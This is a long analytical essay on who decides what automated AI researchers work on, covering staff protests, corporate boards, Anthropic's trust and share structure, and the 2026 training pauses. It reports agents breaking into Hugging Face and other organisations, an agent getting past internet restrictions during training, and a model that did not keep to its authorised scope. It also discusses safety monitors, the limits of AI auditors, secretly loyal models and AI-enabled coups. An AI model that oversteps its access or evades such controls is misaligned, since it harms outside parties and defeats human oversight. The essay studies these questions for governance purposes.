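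Some testing time, though, is set by procedures that people can change. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that the US Food and Drug Administration held a key advisory meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the agency had to give at least 15 days' public notice. A regulator could shorten that part of *b* by changing the procedure. Whoever decides how quickly to review a vaccine may then affect when it arrives more than whoever decides how many automated researchers work on it. Data centres face similar delays. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American projects cancelled because of local opposition in the first three months of 2026.

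### Research funders and corporate laboratories today

Some people already have power over research agendas. A government agency that funds science can move money from one disease to another, or start a programme in a field that nobody was studying. But the agency sets only the broad direction, and many other people decide the details. Scientists usually write the proposals, other scientists judge many of them, and a scientist who is turned down can often try elsewhere.

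Dividing the choice among funders protects against neglect better than it protects against harm. If twenty funders each control 5% of the 100,000 researcher-years in the model and one loses interest in the defence, the others can keep it going. But if one moves its whole 5% from an unrelated field to the weapon, the weapon arrives after 3.25 years instead of 6.25, and the other funders can't prevent this. A single agenda-setter controlling all the effort could stop the weapon, but could just as easily abandon the defence.

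The head of a corporate laboratory has more direct control than a public funder, because a company can assign its employees to projects. But people are slow to move. A specialist in one field needs years of training to become useful in another, and some may refuse to switch. In one large shift of human effort, OpenAI reports that the staff time documented for safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, as it hired new people and existing researchers changed focus. The growth sped up after the July incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so an outside event helped to change the agenda.

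Compute can move much faster. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement, also from July, that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The two figures measure different things, and the compute share probably started from a very low base, but they suggest that machines are much easier to reassign.

One company could also come to direct more research effort than any research funder or corporate laboratory ever has. There are roughly ten million human researchers in the world. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine starting with the equivalent of 100,000 expert AI researchers and doubling from there, which would pass the human total in fewer than seven doublings. If one company controlled that much effort, its leaders could move it from one field to another by changing the AI researchers' instructions and compute, without having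 to recruit or persuade people to do the work.

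## Do human researchers restrain their leaders, and would automation end that?

A chief executive who directs human researchers needs their cooperation. Suppose the head of a frontier company tells a vaccine team to start designing a biological weapon. Some of the team may refuse, and others may resign and take what they know to a competitor. Several will argue, and one might persuade the executive that the plan is foolish as well as wrong. Another might call a journalist or a regulator. Knowing beforehand that the whole team would hear the order may also deter the executive from giving it.

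If leaders don't give an order because they expect staff to object, the decision leaves no trace. The known cases are mostly open conflicts, so they give an incomplete picture of how much staff restrain their leaders. They may also make staff seem more influential than they are, because people remember the protests that worked.

### Why researchers are hard to replace

*Researchers United?* (Brookings, 2025), by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, attributes AI researchers' influence to their scarcity. One technologist told the writer that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. That is hearsay, and the writer adds that the number has grown, but pay packages of $5 million or more a year for standout researchers also suggest scarcity. Many of these jobs require knowledge that takes years of doctoral study to acquire, so a company that loses a team can't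 quickly hire another.

The writer also acknowledges that leaders control the budgets and that perhaps no employee could stop the release of a model alone. Some people have resigned because they had too little say over their company's direction, and others took their places, often with similar ideas. A protest therefore has to involve enough people, or people who are hard enough to replace, that losing them would hurt the company.

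### Google and Project Maven

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to identify objects in drone footage. In early 2018, Google employees learned that the company was working on it. About 4,000 of them eventually signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the project and promise never to build technology for warfare, and around a dozen resigned. That year, a group of engineers in Google's cloud division also refused to build a security feature that would have helped the company win sensitive military contracts, and managers postponed the feature.

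In June, the head of the cloud business told staff that Google would not renew the Maven contract when it expired in 2019. Google then published principles in which it promised not to develop AI for weapons. Employees had changed the company's research agenda, though only about one in twenty of them had signed the letter. They could do so partly because they had found out about the project, and nobody would have objected if a handful of people had done the work in secret.

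The staff had much less effect on the technology. Google let the contract expire and kept working with the military in other areas. The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, including Palantir, a data-analysis company. In February 2025, Google dropped the promise about weapons from its principles. A refusal at one company may slow a project, but it can't stop it if the customer can find someone else to do the work.

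### The return of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and the staff who wanted to follow him. Within three days of the dismissal, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it even though he had voted as a director to dismiss Altman. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

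The OpenAI employees' threat to quit worked without a mass departure because nearly everyone had signed, they had jobs to go to, and the company would have been worth very little without them. But they used their power to help the chief executive, Sam Altman, defeat the board, which was the formal check on him. They may have been right to, but the board had explained so little that they could hardly have judged its reasons.

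This case fits poorly with the view in *Researchers United?* that staff have less incentive than executives to maximise the value of the company's stock regardless of the consequences. Many OpenAI employees were about to sell shares at a company valuation of $86 billion, and the company's collapse would have ended the sale. They probably had other motives, including loyalty and anger at how the board had acted, but the case suggests that staff may not always side with caution.

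The letter determined who would keep setting OpenAI's research agenda, but it gave the staff no lasting say in it. The new board had no employee representative, and employees gained no right to be consulted.

### A letter that executives signed too

In *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published on 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. The signatories came from nearly a dozen firms (Metz and Ghaffary, *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*) and included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

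Given who signed it, the letter was a complaint about competition rather than a protest by staff against their leaders. Competition puts every company and country under pressure not to slow down alone. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, wrote beside his signature that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". If that is right, researchers who persuaded their own chief executive to slow down would achieve little, because the executive would still have to worry about rivals.

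The letter's wording helped it attract so many people. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, praises it for separating the groundwork for a future intervention from the intervention itself, so that people could sign without believing it was time to slow down. Some signatories had serious doubts. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and could do more harm than good, but signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. The drawback of such broad wording is that the letter doesn't name any research its signatories would refuse to do.

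OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the letter, according to *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026). Meta declined to comment, and Google told Bloomberg only that it was committed to developing AI safely and securely. How much of the support was due to the letter is unclear, because Anthropic had already said in June that the world should have the option to slow or pause AI development, as Metz and Ghaffary note, and OpenAI also had to answer for the Hugging Face break-in.

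The letter was about speed, and its clearest effect was on the policy debate. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues responded with detailed proposals, including one on research allocation, although they aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh the drawbacks. If pacing became necessary, they would set thresholds at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move resources from its riskiest research to work that makes further automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI.

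The letter did not bind any company. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, in November the Trump administration was still encouraging AI companies to police themselves on safety. METR's finding that month that Anthropic's progress had sped up doesn't show that the letter failed, because most of the year it covered came before the letter, and the letter had not asked anyone to slow down immediately. But the signatories had made no threats, so a company that ignored them risked losing only their goodwill.

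### Leaders who no longer need cooperation

Google and OpenAI's board each gave way to people the company needed. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers what leaders could do if AI removed that need. The paper is mainly concerned with somebody seizing control of a country, but its argument starts with the workforce.

Even a dictator needs soldiers to fight, civil servants to administer and workers to keep the economy running. Any of these groups can refuse, and people's reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders has been a crucial check on power throughout history. Leaders have to earn people's loyalty and keep it. An AI workforce could be loyal to one person from the start, and wouldn't need to be won over again when the orders changed.

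They give the example of an AI company that develops a system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want it to have ethical limits too, but management argues successfully that these would harm productivity. The system will then carry out unethical instructions as long as they are legal, which might include making the next generation of AI systems secretly loyal to the chief executive. Human engineers might have noticed this and objected, but the system has replaced them.

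Automation could also leave fewer people with access to the best models. Human researchers have access today because they need it for their work. Forethought's researchers think that if AI systems take over that work, access might be limited to senior leaders, who could also direct more of the company's compute to their own projects.

All of this depends on AI systems that surpass the best human experts, and agents at Anthropic and OpenAI are far from that today. A walkout by all of Anthropic's researchers in August 2026 would still have been devastating, because they made the decisions in most of the work and approved the rest.

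A smaller protest may already be easier to withstand. Anthropic reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Judging by code alone, an eighth of them could match the old output, so a leader could keep the company running with only that eighth still loyal. Code is a poor measure of research, and the company would fall behind rivals that had kept all their staff. But as each person directs more agents, a leader needs the agreement of fewer people and can buy it for less money.

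Forethought's researchers expect pressure to make AI systems follow laws and ethical norms as well as orders, particularly in government and the military, and don't think the systems will be slavishly loyal by default. Such systems would help prevent a coup, because a coup is illegal. They would be much less of a check on a research agenda, because a chief executive who moves compute from vaccines to a profitable coding model breaks no law. Human researchers can object to that decision simply because they think it is wrong, while an AI system that refuses only illegal orders would carry it out.

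### Ordinary cost-cutting

A company's staff could lose their ability to restrain its leaders even if no one wants more power. Skilled researchers are expensive, and they may slow down work that AI agents could do faster alone, as a human adviser would now slow down a chess program. If one company replaces its researchers and pulls ahead, shareholders at other companies will ask why theirs haven't done the same. Even a company that never dismisses anyone may gradually leave its researchers with little important work.

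Replacing researchers with AI would also make it harder for people outside the research teams to learn what a company is doing. Researchers talk to colleagues in other departments, friends at other companies and sometimes journalists. If AI systems also write the logs, incident reports and press statements, the company's directors and regulators will have fewer people to ask when an account seems odd. METR's assessment of Anthropic relied partly on interviews with employees, and assessors would have fewer researchers to interview after automation.

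At present, though, the agents are expensive. OpenAI reports that in October 2026 its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at the prices outside customers pay, and that usage at the 90th percentile reached $23,000. Over 250 working days, these figures would come to $600,000 and $5.75 million, so the heaviest users' agents would cost about as much as a star researcher. OpenAI's own costs are probably lower, but the company still seems to be spending more to get more done, not to save on salaries. The cost-cutting argument depends on the price of a given capability continuing to fall, as it generally has once models have acquired it.

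A company with few employees would also be easier to seize. Someone who took over a frontier company today by force or legal trickery would still have to persuade its researchers to come to work. If agents did the research, the new owner would mainly need the computers and the passwords. Threatening or bribing three people is also more practical than doing the same to three hundred. The person who first gains control through automation may therefore not keep it for long, so having a chief executive whom everyone trusts is only partly reassuring.

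If agents had done most of OpenAI's research in November 2023, the board could have let the staff leave and appointed a new chief executive. Automation would then have strengthened the board's formal check on the chief executive, which the employees overrode. But this assumes the agents would have obeyed the board. If Altman had controlled access to them, neither the board nor the staff could have done much to restrain him.

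### How many people see the work

A little probability shows why the number of people who know about a project matters so much. Suppose that *n* people know, and each would report it to an outsider with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If *p* is 1% and 300 people know, the chance that at least one speaks up is about 95%. With ten people, it falls to just under 10%. To bring it back to 95%, each of the ten would have to be about 26 times as likely to speak up. These numbers are invented, and real colleagues don't decide independently. They may all own shares, or all have persuaded themselves that the project is fine. In that case, 300 people provide less protection than the formula implies.

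According to Anthropic figures reported by Mint, the company's research and engineering agents made more than a billion decisions in August 2026, without a person looking at each step. An automatic monitor checked every action before it took place, usually within seconds, and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in all. A second system reviews the records afterwards, flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and passes about 50 of the highest-priority cases to people.

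Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the second system flags one or two transcripts in every thousand. If it flags 100,000 a week, the agents produce 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, and the system refers roughly one in every one to two million to a person.

People at Anthropic see far more of the agents' work than those 50 cases, because they assign tasks, direct many of them closely and review code. But the figures show that the company no longer relies on people to notice when something has gone wrong across the whole system. No company could rely on people for that with tens of millions of transcripts a week. A billion automatic checks may well catch more rogue agents than tired human reviewers would.

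However, catching rogue agents is different from restraining a chief executive. According to Mint, the monitoring is designed to catch immediate threats and behaviour that develops gradually across several agents. An agent that faithfully carries out an executive's bad idea may not trigger an alert, but a human engineer reading the same transcript might ask why the company was doing this at all.

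### What could preserve the restraint

AI systems could take over some of this monitoring. A company with 30,000 agents could assign a thousand of them to read research plans, look for unexplained uses of compute and report what they find. They would provide far more scrutiny than any human staff could, and they would have no shares or careers to protect.

For this to work, the leader must not be able to switch off the auditors or change their instructions, and their reports must go to somebody the leader doesn't control. The auditors also need to be different enough from the systems they watch. A thousand copies of one model are likely to miss the same things, so in the formula above they may count for little more than one person. If somebody has made that model secretly loyal to the chief executive, all the copies will stay silent. Forethought's researchers also warn that outside auditors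 may have weaker AI than the company they are checking, or too little access to its models and training data to detect a hidden loyalty. Somebody still has to read the reports, and if only 50 reach a person each week, whoever chooses those 50 has a lot of power over what people find out.

Automation might also increase the number of people in research, at least at first, because hiring another researcher can be more worthwhile when agents make each one more productive. OpenAI's safety and alignment work grew during 2026 partly through new hires, which is some evidence for this. But OpenAI's researchers told the company they would give up many of their colleagues to keep their coding agents, though that doesn't mean OpenAI plans to employ fewer people.

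Companies will keep hiring researchers only while people can do something that agents can't and there is enough compute for new hires to use. Cheap labour from agents makes researchers more valuable while part of the job still needs a person, but once agents can do that part too, it becomes a reason not to employ researchers. Hiring more people also does little to restrain leaders if each person sees only a small piece of the work. A hundred people who each tune agents for a separate task may know less about where the company is heading than ten who discuss the whole agenda every week.

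A leader could also choose to keep human researchers. Some would do so on principle, and others might do so to protect themselves, because a single person could steal a company that needs only one person to run it. For example, the leader could require several researchers to approve each large training run and accept the delay.

Those researchers would need to understand what they were approving and be able to say no without losing their jobs. The company would also have to be able to tolerate the delay while its competitors went faster. *Pacing the Frontier* describes this difficulty. Even then, a chief executive who keeps staff voluntarily can stop doing so, and may be most tempted to when they start to object. By then a staff walkout may no longer matter, so the arrangement would last only if somebody else had the authority to enforce it.

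## Who decides inside the companies?

Formally, every chief executive who decides what automated researchers work on answers to a board of directors, which appoints them and can overrule or dismiss them. The board is a weaker check when the chief executive chooses the directors, as at Meta and at SpaceX, which owns xAI.

Most research decisions never reach a board, though, so it makes sense to start lower down.

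### From a team's request to an executive's approval

Suppose a team wants to study how thousands of agents behave when they work together, and needs 5,000 chips for three months. Its leader can assign the team's people and agents, but another team is already using the chips, so the request has to go to a manager with authority over both teams. If the request is big enough to affect service to paying customers, it has to go to somebody who can weigh research against products.

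Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described the top of this chain in an October 2025 interview. Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Fidji Simo, who then ran the applications business, decided how to split compute between research and products. The chief scientist and the head of research divided the research share among projects, and a small team moved chips between them. By Brockman's account, about four people made the two decisions that determined most of OpenAI's research allocation. The account is a year old and comes from one of the company's own leaders, and the arrangement may have changed.

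At Anthropic, founders hold the equivalent posts. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists Tom Brown as chief compute officer, Jared Kaplan as chief science officer and Sam McCandlish as chief architect. So the final decision on a large request for compute probably rests with one or more of the seven people who jointly control most of the shareholder votes. The job titles don't show how the founders divide these decisions, or how often they turn a team down.

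Automated researchers may also change which requests get this far. A project that once required forty new employees needed approval from both whoever controlled hiring and whoever controlled the chips. If agents do the work, whoever controls the chips can approve the project alone.

Directors could intervene at any point, because American company law puts a company's business, including its budget, under the direction of its board. In practice they usually consider a plan that executives have written. This puts them in much the same position as Romer and Rosenthal's voters, who could accept or reject the school superintendent's budget but not amend it. If rejecting the plan leaves last year's allocation in place, a board that is happy with that allocation can simply say no, but a board that thinks the company is already doing too much dangerous research gains nothing by rejecting the plan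 and has to write its own or find a new chief executive.

### Who can dismiss the chief executive

The five companies have the same formal rule, that the board appoints and dismisses the chief executive, but very different people choose the board.

| Company | Who chooses the directors | Stock market listing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The non-profit OpenAI Foundation | None yet |
| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses most of them, with a restriction on one seat, and the founders can normally decide the rest | November 2026 |
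| Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, the founders of Google, who together hold just over half the votes | 2004 (as Google) |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, who holds about 60% of the votes | 2012 |
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | Elon Musk, the chief executive, who holds most of the votes | June 2026 |

Zuckerberg and Musk can each outvote all the other shareholders combined. If Meta's directors dismissed Zuckerberg for starting a reckless research programme, he could replace them and return. Their power to dismiss him therefore gives them very little control over him unless he has lost interest in the job. They can still argue with him or resign publicly, which may matter more.

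SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026 and listed its shares in June. The listing raised $75 billion at first and $85.7 billion in total, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). It brought in many new shareholders, who can sell if they dislike Musk's research agenda but can't outvote him.

Google DeepMind has an extra layer of authority above it. Its head answers to Alphabet's chief executive, who can cut the laboratory's compute without asking the board. DeepMind spent years negotiating for a legal structure that would give it more independence from Google, but Google ended the talks in 2021. Alphabet's chief executive doesn't control the shareholder votes, so he could be removed, but two people ultimately hold that power.

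OpenAI has no dominant shareholder. Its business became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, so its directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. The OpenAI Foundation appoints and removes those directors. Microsoft held about 27% of the company immediately after the change, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI IPO Date*, but the Foundation kept control.

In October 2025, the Foundation's board and the company's board had the same members, including Altman, except that Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, sat only on the Foundation's. If the company's directors failed to supervise Altman properly, they would also be nearly all of the people with the power to replace them. The Foundation's control would be a second check only if its board's membership changed.

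The arrangement OpenAI agreed to with the attorneys general of Delaware and California may not last, either. An observer quoted by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised if OpenAI asked to change the agreement should the company's structure make it hard to list at a good price. OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June without deciding when to go ahead, according to *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026). Altman has since suggested that the listing probably won't happen before 2027.

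### Anthropic's seventh director

Anthropic's structure is the most elaborate, and the company changed it for its listing on 19 November 2026. Like OpenAI, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, holds a single share that generally allows it to elect and remove a majority of the directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The founders own another single share through a joint company, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Neither share entitles its holder to any money.

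The trust cannot directly dismiss Dario Amodei, the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. It has to act through the directors it chooses, who are four of the seven on the board, according to The Tech Portal.

But the trust can't fill one of those four seats alone. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, which rewrites an Associated Press story, reports that the trust elects three directors outright and that shareholders, with the founders in the majority, elect another three. The trust nominates the seventh but can't appoint or remove that person unless the board's nominating committee agrees, and the founders will probably control the committee. One of its members is Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that the stock exchange normally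 expects independent directors to handle nominations, but exempts Anthropic as a "controlled company" because of the trust's power over the board.

Suppose the trustees conclude that Anthropic is devoting far too much compute to recursive self-improvement, and the chief executive refuses to change course. They can replace three directors with people who share their view, which gives them three of the board's seven votes and leaves the seventh director with the deciding vote. If that director sides with the founders, the trustees need the nominating committee's permission to choose somebody else, and the committee can refuse. So the trustees can rely on a majority only while the seventh director agrees with them.

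The founders may also be able to overrule the trust if employees join them, according to Mowshowitz's (2026) reading of the filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Anthropic's other employees receive a special class of shares that can vote only on certain matters. Their votes formalize the kind of influence that OpenAI's staff had in 2023, when employees threatened to leave unless Altman returned. They could protect the company from bad trustees, but if automation reduces the staff, the founders will have fewer voters to persuade.

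Before the listing, Anthropic's investors had a similar power. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the trust's designers called it a "modest experiment" and described a safeguard for stockholders, a supermajority that would grow as the technology became more powerful. In June 2026, Fortune still called this supermajority a "kill switch". If Mowshowitz is right about the new arrangement, the people best placed to override the trust are now those whose research decisions it is supposed to supervise.

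The founders' share belongs jointly to Anthropic's seven founders, not to Dario Amodei alone. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that if no majority of the founders agrees on how to vote it, its votes follow those of the public shareholders. The share disappears once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three of them in it for 90 days. With all seven founders, a majority is four. If four left and Dario Amodei and his sister stayed, the two of them would be a majority of the remaining three and could decide how to cast 50.1% of the votes.

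Each founder also has about 1.6% of the total vote through ordinary shares, which brings the seven founders' combined vote to around 61%. Anthropic tells investors that public shareholders generally can't affect the outcome of a vote. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported before the listing that this would be the first time Anthropic's leaders had extra voting power. In that respect, the listing made Anthropic more like Meta, although Meta has no independent trust that chooses most of its directors.

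The listing made it possible for smaller shareholders to sue Anthropic's directors for failing to balance profit against the company's public purpose. Delaware law lets shareholders of a public benefit corporation bring such a suit only if they hold enough shares. In a private company they need 2% of the total, which at Anthropic's offering price would have been worth about $22 billion, but in a listed company $2 million worth is enough. They would still have to persuade a judge that the directors had not weighed the public interest at all, or had weighed it in bad faith. People who own no shares can't bring this kind of case, even if they think the research agenda is dangerous.

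Anthropic's spending commitments give its founders a reason to use compute on things that sell, regardless of who holds the votes. In November, The Tech Portal put the company's purchase and lease commitments at about $895 billion, almost all of it for computing capacity. Anthropic has to pay $69.8 billion of that within a year, and its third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion comes to about $68 billion a year. But the company has well over $100 billion in cash, so it could afford to drop a profitable line of research for a while.

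### Stopping a release and choosing the research

This determines who gets to make decisions about research, but gives a director no guidance on what to decide. The special safety bodies at OpenAI and Anthropic look more relevant, though the clearest power either has is over releases.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation, and Kolter chairs it. Under the agreement with the attorneys general, it can require the company to take safety measures, including halting a model's release. But this power only lets it stop things. If the committee thought OpenAI should devote a fifth of its compute to defences against cyberattack, it could recommend this, and it could hold up a model that lacked such defences. It would find it much harder to start the research if the executives preferred other work.

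Power over releases also takes effect late. An automated researcher is useful to its company as soon as it works, even if the company never sells it. If OpenAI used a model internally for six months to design its successor, the model would have affected the research agenda before a committee that waited for a release could act. The wider power to require safety measures might let Kolter's committee intervene earlier. How far that power reaches is probably the most important open question about the committee, because requiring that a model not train other models, for example, would be a decision about research.

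Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Like any company's board, the full board could direct research allocation. The trust has less power. Its trustees choose directors and give advice, but the S-1 expressly denies them any authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

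The trustees in late October were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organisation, Richard Fontaine of the Center for a New American Security, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. One seat was vacant. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That seems fair, and it is a real limitation if they have to judge whether a chief executive is wrong about the risks of a training run. It matters less for deciding which technologies should come first, where experience in global health or national security might be more useful than more training in machine learning.

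Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are under ordinary corporate governance, so the board can intervene in research as it can in anything else. Its legal powers are the same whether it follows research allocation closely or never discusses it.

Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that investors test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. Authority over research needs the same test and is probably less likely to pass it. Customers notice and directors ask why when a company delays a finished model, but there may be no visible sign when it moves compute away from vaccine research to meet a sales target.

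### The pauses of August and September 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their training, which gives a rare view of this authority in use. OpenAI had discovered in July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. On 18 August, it announced a two-week pause in the training that prepares its latest models for deployment. The pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving scores. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, as it later explained in *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

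On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past the company's internet restrictions and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026), paused all other training, testing and use involving tools for its most capable models. At the end of the month, Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

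Anthropic's agents had also broken into outside organisations during tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), the company said it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks. It also moved about 150 engineers off their existing work.

These were different kinds of decisions. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was a decision about a release, and Kolter's committee had the power to insist on it. Pausing a training run affects research directly, because it frees compute and somebody has to decide how to use it. Moving 150 engineers is plainly a decision about research allocation.

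Both companies announced the pauses in their own names, so the announcements don't show whether a chief executive, a head of research or a committee made the final decision, or whom they consulted first. The rules allowed executives to order every one of these steps without a shareholder vote or a regulator's permission. OpenAI's board could have overruled Altman, and Anthropic's board could have overruled Amodei. The Foundation and the trust could have intervened by replacing directors, but that would have taken longer than some of the pauses lasted. Anthropic's founders did not yet have their special share, because the company planned to issue it just before the listing.

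The episode is good evidence that executives can stop research quickly, even when stopping is to some extent against their own interests. It is much weaker evidence that anyone could have made them stop. Both companies acted after their agents had attacked other people's computers, when embarrassment, legal risk and, no doubt, real alarm gave their leaders strong reasons of their own to stop. A better test of a board would be a case in which the executives wanted to continue. The nearest example is from 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and the staff reversed the decision within days.

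The pauses were also brief. OpenAI restarted its largest run in August, had to stop again in September, and launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November. It had said it would resume after fixing the problems it found, and it may have fixed them. But the people who decided the problems were serious enough to stop for could also decide when to resume.

### Do a company's own rules bind its leaders?

A company can write rules for itself before it is in a hurry. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, tied the development of more capable models to safety measures and committed the company to pause if its models became dangerous before the right safeguards were ready. If this had worked as intended, a future chief executive who wanted to continue anyway would have had to break a public promise.

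In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy to rely on published safety plans and regular risk reports, and dropped its promise to pause whenever safeguards are inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that Anthropic would no longer hold back if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

Under the earlier policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which had no veto. The board could have refused to end the promise, and the trust could have tried to change the board, but the people who could propose ending the promise were also bound by it.

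There is a respectable argument for the change. If Anthropic stops alone, its competitors will carry on, and it may lose influence over the industry without making it any safer. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* made much the same point about every company. If a company thinks keeping a promise would do harm, withdrawing it publicly may be more honest than finding a loophole later.

Even so, this is close to the worst result for anyone who hoped that company rules could limit executives. The promise to pause was useful because pausing would set the company back, mainly by helping its competitors. A rule that no longer applies when competitors are close behind will probably not apply in the situations it was written for. The company also rewrote the policy before it had been forced to choose between pausing and keeping its market position, so nobody knows whether it would have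 kept the original promise.

The policy still had some effect, because it made the change visible and critics could compare the two versions line by line. An executive with no written policy could have made the same decision without telling anyone. The change also doesn't mean that Anthropic will never pause, since it stopped some training only six months later. But its leaders chose to stop in August, whereas the old policy would have required them to stop in some cases.

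Amodei made a new promise on the day of the listing. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes him saying that Anthropic "will pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as it takes to be confident that they are safe and under human control. The promise covers training, where much of the research happens, as well as releases, but it leaves Anthropic's leaders to decide how much confidence is enough.

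The promise is also hard to reconcile with what Anthropic told investors. On Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, the company won't slow frontier AI development on its own, its core plan is recursive self-improvement, and it expects to lose to rivals without it. Investors who bought shares on that basis can't vote Amodei out for slowing down, but they can sell, and employees who own shares would lose money if the price fell.

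### How much should executives decide alone?

The best argument for executive discretion is speed. When agents are attacking another company's computers, somebody should be able to stop them the same day, without waiting for a board meeting. In the earlier arrival-time example, a company with ten times the research effort finished a weapon in under five months, well before the board's annual review. Boards that meet a few times a year can't supervise research on that timescale unless they delegate most of the decisions, and executives are the obvious choice to make them.

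Executives also tend to know more about the research than board members do. Several of Anthropic's founders are researchers, and a director from a drug company or a streaming service would struggle to tell them which experiment on a new architecture deserves more compute. It is also clear whom to blame when one person decides, while a committee can make a cowardly decision that none of its members would have made alone.

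Founder control may help executives resist investors who want faster returns. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicts that Anthropic will spend its first years on the market asking for patience while it burns billions of dollars. Lichtenberg cites research by the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that technology companies with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years after listing, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. This may only mean that founders of the most promising companies can demand extra votes and still find buyers. The comparison also measures shareholder returns, which could be very good even if a company chose a terrible order in which to develop technologies.

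The argument from responsibility works only if somebody can hold the executive responsible. Musk and Zuckerberg may take all the blame for a bad research agenda and still keep their jobs. Stavros Gadinis, a Berkeley law professor quoted by HeadTopics, thinks Anthropic's trust can hold the company to account on questions such as AI safety, but only up to a point. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, says in the same article that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. Daniela Amodei chairs the board that would then have to hold her brother Dario, the chief executive, to account.

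Knowing how to train a model helps a great deal in choosing between two ways of training it, but much less in deciding whether a year's compute should go to vaccines, weapons detection or a model that replaces accountants. Reasonable people could agree on all the technical facts and still disagree about that. Executives are no better qualified to make that choice for everyone else than the people who would live with the results, and they have far more money at stake.

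Speed is the most persuasive of these arguments, but it mainly supports a power to stop research, since few emergencies require a company to rapidly expand a risky project. A company could therefore let its executives halt any research at once, but require the board's consent before they restart it or move a large share of compute into a dangerous field. The company would lose ground during the delay if competitors didn't wait, and directors would need enough technical help to evaluate requests rather than approve them automatically. The OpenAI Foundation could insist on such a rule by choosing directors who would adopt it, but the chief executive of Meta or SpaceX could replace any director who refused consent.

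## Can a government take over the choice?

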